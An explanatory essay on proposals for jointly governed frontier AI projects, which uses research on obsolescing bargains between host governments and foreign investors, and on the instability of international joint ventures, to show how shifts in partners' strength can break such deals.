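# Obsolescing bargains and joint-venture instability as models for shared AI projects

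## What is a shared AI project, and why might its members fall out?

A shared AI project is one in which two or more governments or companies together fund, own or govern the development of advanced AI. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The members would pool money and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) and would have some say over the results. The main result would be a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or copy the model. No group of governments has yet trained a frontier model together, though several have begun to plan something similar.

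Partners in such a project would have to agree on terms at the start and then live with them as their relative strength changed. A country that joined mainly to provide money might have its own engineers and chips after some years. Another might fall behind until the others no longer needed it.

### Proposals and existing efforts

Most of the proposals are named after older international bodies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as work in progress, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. A coalition of democracies led by the United States would hold a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than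 people can. The United States would decide most questions, and its partners would have a real say in a few major ones.

"CERN for AI" takes its name from the European particle physics laboratory. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European-led public laboratory for trustworthy AI, open to partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, and member countries would keep ultimate control. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private laboratory for countries other than the United States and China. According to an article in the Taipei Times (2025), this laboratory would train open-source base models and give them away. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues similarly for a partnership of "bridge powers", which could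 serve industries that will not deploy AI at scale until they can control and rely on it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, returns to American leadership and proposes an allied public-private partnership that resembles the F-35 fighter programme. Allies and companies would share the costs and get some access, and the US government would probably consult them and then decide. The proposals therefore differ in the balance of power among members as well as in institutional form. In Belfield's plan and in "Intelsat for AGI", one member is far stronger than the rest from the start. The European and middle-power plans have no such member, and are partly meant to reduce dependence on the United States.

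On 2 December 2026, seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, it will be a non-profit laboratory with initial funding of more than €1 billion. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will start operating in the second quarter of 2027. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes what looks like a forerunner, a plan by France, Germany and the Commission that was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026.

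This is small compared with the proposals. A hundred million chip-hours a year is roughly 11,400 chips running continuously, and CFG noted in early 2025 that private developers were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. The funding is about a thirtieth of what CFG thought a CERN for AI would need.

Project Tapestry is a looser arrangement run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations. It is meant to let institutions in different countries train one base model together while each keeps its own data and computers. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports that the first test ended on 1 September 2026. Four sites, with organisations from India, Australia and the United States, trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. When the sites merged their weights half as often, with total training held constant, the result was about a third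 worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of updates from its peer. The organisers plan a small base model by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale effort would come in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if they find the compute, data and capital.

### Why share control at all?

The most obvious reason to share an AI project is cost. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run cost $10–100 million and that, on past trends, this would rise to $10–100 billion within a decade, with the computing cluster costing about ten times as much as the run. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of this decade, which is at least ten times higher and sooner, so both estimates deserve caution. Either would put frontier training beyond most national budgets. Members could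 also contribute more than money. ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, hold key positions in the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap or plentiful energy.

This argument depends on compute continuing to matter as much as it has. Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if larger training runs stop producing better models, or if better algorithms make large clusters less necessary. Pooling also might not be enough. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, notes that middle powers have failed for years to get anywhere near the frontier, and that even companies close to it are struggling to profit from second place. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that these countries cannot match the United States or China in every layer of the technology, though it also advises them not to try.

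Another reason to share control is the fear that one state alone will have much more powerful AI than any other. That state might gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way on everything that matters and to keep that position indefinitely. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that, if AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are much more doubtful that such an advantage is technically possible. But they point out that a rival that merely believed in it, and feared for its survival, might attack before the leader got there.

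Patell and Guest explain that the leader would struggle to reassure others with a promise of restraint, because the promise has to hold in a future where the leader is far more powerful and the penalties that restrain it now may look trivial. They call this the power shift problem. The United States could stake its reputation on restraint, but an aggressive government could make the same pledge, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it, unless the damage to its reputation outweighed the gains. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict even when both sides know everything about each other. They think reassurance becomes easier, though, when the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the leader would abuse it, which seems the more realistic case.

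Joint development offers a way out of this, because the leading state would give up sole possession of the AI instead of promising to use it gently. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make it difficult or impossible for a state to threaten others' survival later. Counting a shared AI project as one of these steps is an inference from their definition, but the proposals do contain the idea. Forethought wants safeguards in the data centres and the weights so that the United States cannot take over the project once AGI exists. Belfield argues that a surprise attack would be harder to prepare in a joint project, because someone would first have to persuade allies and companies to go along with it in secret. The members would also have to tell one another when each training run would happen and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of that information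 on to rivals.

How far this reassures a state depends on whether it is a member. Belfield considers a joint project of the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, so the state with the most to fear would be outside the project. The allies inside would still worry about one state's future strength, but that state would now be a fellow member, and they would have money in the same venture.

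### What a change in strength does to the deal

A small example helps here. Suppose that a joint project is worth 100 to its two members, A and B, and that each could get 20 by working alone. The 20 is a member's *outside option*: what it would get if it left the arrangement. Together the two are 60 better off than apart, and if they split this gain equally, each ends up with 20 + 30 = 50. More generally, if the project is worth V and the outside options are a and b, then A receives

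a + (V − a − b) / 2

and B receives the rest. The equal split is an assumption of convenience. A tougher bargainer may get more of the gain, but under almost any fixed rule for dividing it, a member's share goes up when its own outside option does.

Now suppose A learns so much from the project that it could do most of the work itself, and its outside option rises to 60. The project is still worth 100, but the gain from staying together shrinks to 20, so A gets 60 + 10 = 70 and B gets 20 + 10 = 30. B loses 20 because A needs it less, even though B contributes exactly what it did before.

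If A's outside option rises further, to 85, the two outside options add up to 105, and no division of 100 can give both members as much as they would get by leaving. The project ends, but nothing is wasted, because the members now produce more apart than they did together.

Suppose now that B must first build a data centre for 40, and that the 20 it could get alone is what the data centre would earn outside the project. If B never builds, it spends nothing and gets nothing. If it builds, 20 of the 40 is a *sunk investment*, spending that it cannot recover by leaving. With a split of 50 each, B would come out 10 ahead. But B can see that A will learn and the terms will then move to 70 for A and 30 for B, so B would have spent 40 to get 30. B therefore stays out. A gets only the 20 it could get alone at the start, whereas the joint project would have brought the two of them 60 in total after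 the cost of the data centre.

B fears *hold-up*, in which one partner demands better terms after the other has made a sunk investment. Before building, B would refuse any share below 40. After building, B does better to accept 21 than to walk away with 20, and A knows this. A could try to exploit this even without growing stronger, although a good outside option makes the demand much more credible.

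Both members would gain if A could bind itself to the equal split. A would have 50 instead of 20, and B would have 10 instead of nothing. But once B has spent its money, A does better by asking for 70, and B does better by agreeing than by refusing. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that is good for everyone fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now. An early payment can sometimes solve it. If A paid 15 of B's 40 at the outset, B would finish 5 ahead even if A later took 70, and A would still have 55. But A would need the money early, and both would need a fair idea of how much stronger A was going to become.

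Shifting power can therefore lead to new terms, to a break-up, or to a project that never starts. Researchers can count rewritten contracts and dissolved ventures, but a project that a wary partner declined to join usually leaves no record. As a result, studies of existing partnerships will tend to miss the cases where the commitment problem does the most harm.

Writing on shared AI projects often discusses outside options, though not always by that name. Belfield thinks American allies could gain some leverage over Washington by threatening to build their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology and British and Canadian researchers. He calls this very much a second-best, and doubts that East Asian countries that rely on American defence could carry it through. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that might persuade the United States to share control in the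 first place. If Leicht is right about the middle powers' record, these threats are weak, and the example implies that the allies would have to settle for a small share.

Design also matters, though applying this point to AI is an inference. In Project Tapestry, each partner keeps its own data and compute and may build models that it fully owns from the shared base. In the first test, a site carried on training when a peer dropped off. A partner in such a scheme has little to lose by leaving, which protects it from hold-up but also gives it little reason to stay. A laboratory that gives its models away has a related problem, since a country could use them without paying. Because weights can be copied, two members might also each leave with nearly the whole product. Their outside options could then exceed the value of the project almost immediately, which could hardly happen with a jointly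 owned factory.

Two bodies of research on international business have followed partnerships through shifts of this kind. The first covers foreign investors and host governments. A company that is still deciding where to dig a mine can play one country off against another, but once it has dug, it cannot move the mine, and the government can ask for more. Scholars call this an obsolescing bargain, and the investor is in the same position as B after B has built the data centre. The second covers international joint ventures, which are separate businesses that parent firms from at least two countries own together. The usual source of trouble is that one parent learns the other's skills, as A did when its outside option went from 20 to 60, and the venture then changes hands or closes. Both bodies of research were developed outside AI, so applying them to a shared AI project is an inference. Such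 a project would probably have both a data centre on a partner's soil, which is more like the mine, and know-how that engineers carry home, which is more like the skills learned in a joint venture.

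## Why do host governments rewrite deals after foreign investors have built?

The term "obsolescing bargain" comes from Raymond Vernon's 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Vernon applied the idea to foreign companies that extracted oil and minerals in developing countries. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) recounts that he thought friction between companies and states was inevitable. A company pursues profit across many countries for its shareholders, while a government has wider aims and answers to its own citizens.

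### How the terms move

Before construction begins, the government and the company need each other. The government controls the ore deposit but lacks the technical knowledge or the credit to develop it, and the company has both. They can agree on any terms that at least cover the company's cost of capital and leave the government better off than if the ore stayed in the ground. Their relative bargaining strength determines where the terms settle within that range.

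At this stage the company usually has more bargaining power than the government. It can compare several countries, few rivals have its skills, and nobody knows yet whether the deposit will be profitable. The uncertainty alone can justify generous terms. If one exploration project in four succeeds and each costs 100, the company needs 400 from the successful one to break even, so it will ask for low taxes, or none in the first years.

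Once the company builds, most of its spending is sunk. If the mine works, the risk that justified the terms is gone. People in the host country see an income of 400 on an outlay of 100, and the three failures may well have happened elsewhere. Eden, Lenway and Schuler note in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that a government is especially likely to become unhappy with the deal when the project earns much more than either side expected and sends large profits home to the parent company.

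Meanwhile, local firms pick up the technology, and some may eventually be able to replace the foreign company. The company's outside option has shrunk since entry while the government's has grown, so the government asks for more. It may raise taxes, demand part of the ownership or, at the extreme, seize the mine without paying for it. *Price or politics*, an article on mining, defines expropriation broadly enough to include all of these, as any act that gives a country more of the output than the original contract allowed. Most statistics include only cases in which the foreign owner lost its property.

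Rich countries also change the terms after investors have built. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) mentions that Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. Leaving aside other taxes and allowances, a company kept £55 of every £100 of profit subject to this tax at the start and £25 at the end. But oil prices also soared in 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was a response to the windfall and how much happened because companies could not easily move what they had built.

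In 1971 Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda got none. Eden and colleagues take their explanation from Theodore Moran, a political scientist who studied the Chilean industry. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, so seizing its mines without payment would have hurt other people whom the government had reason to care about. Anaconda had no such allies in Chile. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, but it suggests that an investor can still have influence after it has lost the power to leave.

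### When a host does better to keep the deal

A government can seize almost anything on its own territory, but usually does not. Thomas and Worrall look for the reason in what the host would lose afterwards. They assume that no court can force a sovereign state to honour a contract with a foreign company, so an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

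In their model, the same events repeat every year. The company decides how much to invest, chance determines how good the year is, and the host then either takes its agreed payment or confiscates the whole output. If it confiscates, the company never invests again. So the host keeps the agreement when this year's payment plus the present value of its expected later payments is at least the value of this year's entire output. If there were only one year, or a known last year, the host would certainly confiscate, and the company would expect this and not invest.

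A simplified version makes the trade-off easier to see. Let the project produce output worth 1 every year, and let the host receive a share *s* of it. Let *d* be the host's discount factor, the value today of 1 unit due next year. If the host keeps the deal for good, it receives

s + ds + d²s + … = s / (1 − d).

If it seizes the project, it takes one full year's output first. Outside investment then stops, and the host runs the asset by itself at a fraction *k* of full output, which is worth

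1 + dk + d²k + … = 1 + dk / (1 − d).

Comparing the two, the host keeps the deal only if

s ≥ (1 − d) + d·k.

The condition omits running costs and any penalty for the seizure. It also holds *k* and the yearly output constant, which would poorly describe fast-ageing equipment such as AI chips. Thomas and Worrall's main model corresponds to *k* = 0, because their host cannot operate the project. They note that a host with an inferior technology would add a term to the condition, here *d·k*, without changing the character of their results.

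| Fraction of output the host could produce alone (k) | Share it must receive if d = 0.9 | Share it must receive if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

A patient host that cannot run the mine will accept a tenth of the output. Once it can produce half as much alone, it needs more than half of the total. In the first row, an impatient host needs twice as much as a patient one. Patience makes hardly any difference in the last row, because a host that already knows how to run the mine gives up little by seizing it.

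If the company needs 0.30 of the output to cover its costs, it can offer the host at most 0.70. With *d* = 0.9, that stops being enough when *k* passes two thirds. The commitment problem then returns, because a company that expects the host to learn this much, and cannot earn its money back before then, will not build in the first place.

In Thomas and Worrall's model, the host's share may be too small to deter it from seizing a project built at its efficient size. The company can then build less, so that there is less to seize, but it does better if it also postpones the host's payments. A host that cares only about total present value will accept the delay if the later payments are large enough to make up for it. As those payments come closer, the host has more to lose from a breach, so the company can safely invest more.

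They illustrate this with a project that produces nothing in half of all years. In the other half, output is four times the square root of the amount invested, and the efficient investment is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give a first investment of only 0.29 under the contract that suits the company best. Investment rises to 0.44 after one good year, then to 0.65, 0.98 and 1 after further good years, while bad years leave it unchanged. The host receives nothing in the first three good years, about 17% of output in the fourth, and about 18% in every good year after that.

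The two sides agreed at the outset on a tax holiday followed by a growing share for the government, because that schedule made the agreement safe. From outside, this looks a lot like Vernon's story, but nobody has broken a promise or learned anything. Some real contracts of the early 1970s openly worked this way. The Andean Pact countries, for example, required new foreign firms to sell 51% of their ownership over 15 to 20 years. A rise in the host's share is therefore weak evidence of hold-up unless one also knows the original contract's terms.

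Companies have also made seizure less attractive by placing different stages of production in different countries, or by choosing technology that is hard to operate without outside help, both of which lower *k*. They also hold back investment. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new national energy policy, and later resumed it in six separate stages. Thomas and Worrall also cite evidence from Moran that chemical and petrochemical companies staged their investments even where there were engineering and cost reasons not to, so that they would have something new to offer when the government came back with demands. These protections make the plant less efficient than it could have been.

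### What the counts of seizures show

Seizures were frequent in the 1960s and 1970s. Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 developing countries forced foreign owners to give up at least 1,535 firms, according to a count by the political scientist Stephen Kobrin cited by Thomas and Worrall. The count includes forced sales and renegotiations as well as direct expropriation. But these firms made up only 4.4% of foreign-owned business in those countries by book value.

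Counting firms can mislead, because one seizure may involve a giant oil company and another may involve 233 tea estates. Kobrin therefore also counted "acts", treating all the firms that one country took in one industry in one year as a single act. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, found 598 such acts in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. Most came in the 1970s, and the number dropped sharply after 1979. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that seizures kept declining from 1980 to 1992, as Kobrin had expected. They became more frequent again from the mid-1990s, with mining and oil companies the most exposed, but did not return to the level of the 1970s.

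Kobrin's reasons for the decline in seizures, which Kennedy summarises, only partly support the idea that Vernon's model had stopped working. Developing countries had already nationalised nearly all of their mining and petroleum by 1976, so there was little left to take. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Governments had become more competent and could regulate foreign companies instead of seizing them, and they needed foreign capital to cope with high oil prices and growing debts. Only the need for capital implies that hosts had become weaker. A government that can tax and regulate effectively may be rewriting as many deals as before, but those changes would not appear in a count of seizures.

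*Price or politics* adds a simpler explanation for the years when host governments seized few mines. Mineral prices slumped at the end of the 1970s and, with a few exceptions, stayed low for two decades, and an unprofitable mine is hardly worth seizing. This fits Thomas and Worrall's model, in which a host is most tempted to seize an investment when its output is most valuable. Those years were therefore a poor test of whether hosts could be trusted.

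Kennedy raises a deeper objection, that mass expropriation was a political reaction to dependence rather than a calculation of relative bargaining power. Just 28 governments, out of more than 300 that held power in the 79 countries, carried out 374 of the 598 acts. They nationalised companies in every major sector, including banks, insurers and factories as well as mines. Most had come to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, and nearly all had strong military support and a leader determined to end dependence on foreigners. Kennedy compares Salvador Allende in Chile with João Goulart in Brazil, Juan Perón in Argentina and Víctor Paz in Bolivia, who had similar socialist aims. Foreign companies still dominated Chile's most important industry when Allende took office, whereas in the other three countries the state had already taken over such industries or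 foreigners had never controlled them.

The tests in *Expropriation of foreign direct investments*, a statistical article in the journal Public Choice, likewise did not support the hypothesis that governments chose their targets by weighing national costs and benefits according to each industry's technology. Political self-interest explained their choices better.

By contrast, Thomas and Worrall quote Kobrin's judgement that ideological mass seizures occurred in only a small minority of countries, and that elsewhere governments used forced divestment as one of several ways to gain control over foreign investors. Both claims can be true, because Kobrin was counting countries and Kennedy was counting acts. A few revolutionary governments account for most of the acts, and Vernon's model may still describe the larger number of governments that took companies only occasionally. If so, the wave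 of nationalisations supports the obsolescing bargain less than it first appears to.

### Factories are harder to squeeze than mines

Manufacturing gives a cleaner test because the model predicts that it should differ from mining. A factory is often smaller and easier to move than a mine, and much of its value lies in knowledge the host cannot easily copy. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, collected data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He measured bargaining success by the parent company's share of ownership. Many governments wanted local owners, so a company that kept a large share had presumably bargained well.

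Kobrin recognised that the measure is rough. A parent that holds 60% has done badly if it wanted 100% and the government would have accepted 50%, but rather well if it wanted 66% and the government was aiming for 40%. The results still supported the idea that ownership depends on bargaining power, but Kobrin found no built-in tendency for manufacturing bargains to obsolesce. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the factory was not closely tied into a worldwide production network. The bargain would obsolesce very slowly where technology kept changing, and the company might even gain bargaining power.

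*Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (Fagre and Wells, 1982) had already found that a company's level of technology appeared to affect how much foreign ownership it kept. A host may learn to run the existing factory but still be unable to design the next product, so *k* in the condition above never gets very high.

In Mexico's car industry, power shifted toward the foreign investors after they arrived. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found in 1979 that the Mexican government was strongest when the foreign carmakers were still asking to enter, because they wanted access to its market. Once the carmakers had invested in Mexico, local suppliers and dealers who had put their own money into the business came to depend on them and lobbied on their behalf. Mexico also still needed the carmakers' technology.

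Manufacturers' bargains can still obsolesce, however. Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, found this among American and European companies in India, whose ownership he followed over fifteen years, after the country had passed restrictive legislation. American companies kept a smaller part of their original ownership than British and other European ones. He tested nine influences on two outcomes that earlier studies had tended to merge: how much a company owned at a given time, and how much of its earlier share it kept. Some factors that explained the first mattered less for the second or affected it differently. Eden and colleagues report that companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their shares.

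Kobrin compared many countries but did not follow each subsidiary over time, whereas Vachani followed companies over time in India. A change in the law set off the process there, so the Indian result shows what can happen when a government decides to act, but it is weaker evidence on whether bargains decay by themselves. Vachani also took account of the benefits that companies received from the government in return for giving up equity, so part of their apparent loss was an exchange.

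Mobility can protect even an oil company. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program, foreign oil companies moved their drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and enlisted the help of the United States government. Eden and colleagues, drawing on a 1986 study by Barbara Jenkins, report that these steps defeated the programme. The companies could not move their existing wells out of the Canadian government's reach, but Canada also wanted new wells, which they had not yet drilled. This suggests that a partner in a shared AI project would be safer if the others still needed its next generation of chips or models than if it had delivered everything at the start.

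### Can treaties hold a host to its word?

Investors can also look for protection beyond their own contracts, in rules agreed between governments. Ramamurti (2001) argues in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'* that the traditional model of one company facing one government is out of date, because bargaining now takes place on two tiers. On the upper tier, governments negotiate general rules on foreign investment with one another, either directly or through international institutions. On the lower tier, individual companies and host governments bargain within those rules.

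A bilateral investment treaty is one such set of rules. The host promises another country to respect its investors' property, and the treaty usually lets an investor take a dispute to international arbitration. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, a theoretical paper, argues that such a treaty can overcome the hold-up problem by limiting the host's ability to change agreements after making them. Such a limit would give the weaker partner in a commitment problem the assurance it needs.

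The condition for keeping a deal can be extended to show how much a treaty would have to do. Suppose that a seizing host expects to pay a penalty worth *c* years of output. The share it needs then falls to

(1 − d)(1 − c) + d·k.

With *d* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.5, a host that receives 0.30 of the output would normally seize the project, since it needs 0.55. An expected penalty worth two and a half years of output would be just enough to deter it. If the host thinks it has only an even chance of ever paying, the award has to be twice that size.

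There are good reasons to doubt that hosts always expect to pay. The World Bank Group's arbitration centre, ICSID, makes legally binding awards, but Thomas and Worrall observe that it cannot ultimately extract more than the host is willing to hand over. Eden reports that Vernon, in his last book (1998), considered investment treaties fragile and easy to breach. He expected new conflict after the calm of the 1990s, with governments asking each established investor, "What have you done for me lately?" *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining* (Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula, 2024) adds that governments can renegotiate the treaties themselves. One example it gives of hold-up that still occurred is the attempt to renegotiate the American energy company Enron's contract for its Dabhol power station in India.

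Punishment by the investor's home country has a poor record as well. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to a country that expropriated American property and did not compensate the owners within six months. The United States invoked it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American companies. Sri Lanka responded by nationalising virtually all the other petroleum marketing facilities too. Because the amendment cut off all aid at the first offence, Sri Lanka had none left to lose by doing so.

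Signing a treaty also takes away some of the host's freedom. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* offers one possible reason why so many countries have signed anyway. If a few poor countries sign, they become more attractive to investors, and the others may then feel obliged to follow. Once all have signed, none has an advantage, and every host may be worse off than if none had signed.

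Arbitration can also rest on an investor's own contract with the state. Altiorem's *Reforming investment contracts* gives figures from a policy brief by del Rosario Lago, Sarmiento and Nikièma (2026), *Reforming Investment Contracts*. About 15% of the cases that ICSID registered between 1973 and 2025 relied on investment contracts. The share was 21% in 2025, up from 6% in 2024, though one year's jump may not last. These figures cover only cases in which the contract failed to prevent a dispute, so they omit those in which a government considered the likely award and left the deal alone.

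### More parties and repeated bargains

Vernon's model has two parties and one main turning point. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) uses the Canadian car industry to examine what happens when a second group of foreign companies arrives after the first has settled in. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler invested early in the twentieth century, bought up the domestic firms and dominated the industry from the 1920s. The Auto Pact, a 1965 trade agreement with the United States, formalized their position. When Honda, Toyota and Hyundai began building plants in Canada in the mid-1980s, the government had to bargain with both groups at once.

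By then the three American companies had become insiders, which Eden and Molot define as foreign firms that the government sees and treats as domestic. In the simple version of Vernon's model, time in the country makes a company vulnerable because its assets are stuck there. Eden and Molot argue that time also earns it legitimacy, and that newcomers suffer from being foreign. They tested their argument on nine policy decisions and concluded that foreignness and rivalry between the companies helped determine who won and who lost. The newcomers also affect the older bargain, because a government with two groups of carmakers can play one against the other. Its outside option may therefore improve even if no local firm has learned to build a car.

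Eden and colleagues propose replacing the obsolescing bargain with a political bargaining model. They keep Vernon's claim that outcomes depend on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but drop the assumptions that entry is the decisive moment and that power must then shift to the host. In their model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over taxes, regulation, trade rules and other issues, usually for a whole industry at a time. Their aims may conflict on one issue and overlap on another. A democratic government also has to consider voters, unions and its international commitments, any of which may stop it from using its bargaining power. The obsolescing bargain becomes a special case in which the two sides' goals conflict and the host's resources grow faster than the company's.

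A model that allows power to move in either direction describes the Canadian and Mexican car industries much better than a one-way shift does, but it is harder to test. Vernon's model can be shown to be wrong, and in much of manufacturing it apparently was. The two-way model will fit almost any outcome unless someone specifies beforehand which resources and constraints count, and how much.

Bhaumik and colleagues take a step in that direction by asking what a government wants. In their version, it gives some weight to the welfare of the whole population and some to the private benefits of the political elite, and the weights differ between political systems. The government and the company then split the gain from an agreement, and the split depends on both sides' outside options, much as it did for A and B. The government might prefer a less efficient domestic firm to the foreign one because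 domestic ownership is popular or the firm's owners are political allies.

The same idea helps reconcile Kennedy's revolutionaries with the condition for keeping a deal. Besides output, the fraction *k* can include whatever else the people in power value about running the asset, such as the satisfaction of having thrown the foreigners out. It might be 0.5 for a technician in the finance ministry but might exceed 1 for a government that took power by promising to end foreign control. The company could then hand over its entire output every year and still lose the mine.

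## How often do international joint ventures end, and is an ending a failure?

A host government can seize a mine from its owner, but partners in an international joint venture already own the business together, so a conflict between them usually ends with one partner leaving, one buying the other out, or the business closing. *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* (Hennart, Kim and Zeng, 1998) reports that the best-known estimates of how many of these ventures break up run from a third to two thirds. The range is wide partly because researchers count different things.

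### What counts as an ending

The narrowest measure includes only liquidations, in which the partners close the business. Broader measures add sales to one of the partners or to an outsider. In *Joint venture survival in multinational corporations* (1971), Lawrence Franko also included some ventures that continued. He treated a venture as unstable if the multinational parent's share crossed 50% or 95%, if the parent sold its interest, or if the venture closed. A rise from 45% to 55% therefore counted as instability, but a rise from 55% to 90% did not.

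Other researchers ask whether the partners expected the change. In *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, Inkpen and Beamish define instability as a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one of them considers unplanned and premature. A buyout that one partner has prepared for years still counts if it surprises the other.

An invented sample shows how much the definition matters. Suppose that someone follows 100 joint ventures for ten years, with these results:

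| What happened | Ventures | Of these, unplanned and premature for at least one partner |
|---|---|---|
| The partners closed the business | 12 | 9 |
| One partner bought out the other | 20 | 8 |
| The partners sold the business to an outsider | 6 | 5 |
| The business continued, but the majority owner changed | 14 | 6 |
| The business continued with no major change | 48 | 0 |

Counting only closures gives an instability rate of 12%. Adding sales to outsiders raises it to 18%, adding buyouts raises it to 38%, and adding changes of majority owner raises it to 52%. A researcher using Inkpen and Beamish's definition would add up the last column and report 28%.

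Planned endings like the one in this example seem to be rare in practice. In *Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures*, Makino, Chan and colleagues (2007) distinguished intended endings, where the venture had achieved its original purpose, from unintended ones, where unforeseen events ended it. Only about 10% of endings were intended, though the share varied noticeably with the partners' purpose in founding the venture.

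But an unintended ending does not have to involve a quarrel. The unforeseen events could come from outside the venture, from inside it, or from the relationship between the partners, so the 90% includes endings caused by a recession as well as those caused by a betrayal. The 90% is a share of endings, not of ventures. If 40 out of 100 ventures ended, about 36 would have ended unintentionally.

### Ventures that have not ended yet

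The measured failure rate also depends on how long researchers follow the ventures. A venture founded last year has had little time to fail, so counting it as a survivor makes joint ventures look safer than they are. Leaving it out creates the opposite error, because the sample still includes ventures of the same age that have already collapsed.

Bruce Kogut, a management scholar, dealt with this problem in his research on 92 manufacturing joint ventures in the United States. As he explains in Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, he calculated the yearly exit rate, or hazard rate, by dividing the number of ventures that ended in a given year of life by the number still at risk of ending in that year. Medical researchers use the same kind of model to estimate, for example, how much smoking raises the chance of cancer.

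A venture that is two years old when the study stops belongs in the calculation for its first two years and then drops out of it. Statisticians call such an observation censored. They know that the venture lasted at least two years, but not how much longer it will last. Here is another invented sample of 100 ventures:

| Year of life | Ventures at risk | Ended that year | Exit rate | Estimated share still alive at year's end |
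|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 15% | 73% |

After the first year, 15 ventures leave the count because they were only one year old when the study stopped. Another 12 leave after the second year. The last column is the survival curve, found by multiplying the yearly chances of survival: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.73. An estimated 27% of ventures therefore end within three years. Treating the 27 unfinished ventures as survivors would give 22%, and discarding them would give 30%. The method assumes that young ventures will face the same risks as older ones did at the same age. This assumption would be wrong if, say, recent partners had learned to write better contracts.

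*The Stability of Joint Ventures* (Kogut, 1989) used a hazard model to weigh partners' incentives to cooperate against the rivalry in their industry. More than a third of the ventures failed within seven years. A constant failure rate of about 6% a year would produce this result, but the risk probably changes as a venture ages. In *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, Park and Russo found that the failure rate of electronics joint ventures peaked in mid-life and then declined. A few early years without trouble are therefore weak evidence that a partnership will last.

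### Joint ventures compared with other businesses

Even an accurate survival curve does not show that shared ownership causes joint ventures to end. Hennart and colleagues point out that foreign businesses face ordinary commercial risk whether they have one parent or two. A parent may also change its strategy and sell a healthy subsidiary. If 40% of joint ventures and 35% of wholly owned subsidiaries ended over the same period, the gap to explain would be 5 percentage points.

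Hennart and colleagues studied 355 stakes that Japanese companies held in American manufacturers. The companies gave up stakes in joint ventures more often than wholly owned subsidiaries because they sold them more often, not because they liquidated them more often. A business that is sold can continue under its new owner, so joint ownership seems to have raised the chance that a partner would leave without raising the chance that the factory would close.

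Li (1995), in *Foreign Entry and Survival*, studied foreign subsidiaries in the American computer and pharmaceutical industries between 1974 and 1989. Joint ventures and acquired firms both had higher exit rates than subsidiaries that the parent had built from scratch. In *Joint Venture Performance Revisited* (2004), which covers 27,974 foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies worldwide, Delios and Beamish found that joint ventures had exit rates comparable to those of wholly owned subsidiaries and did at least as well financially.

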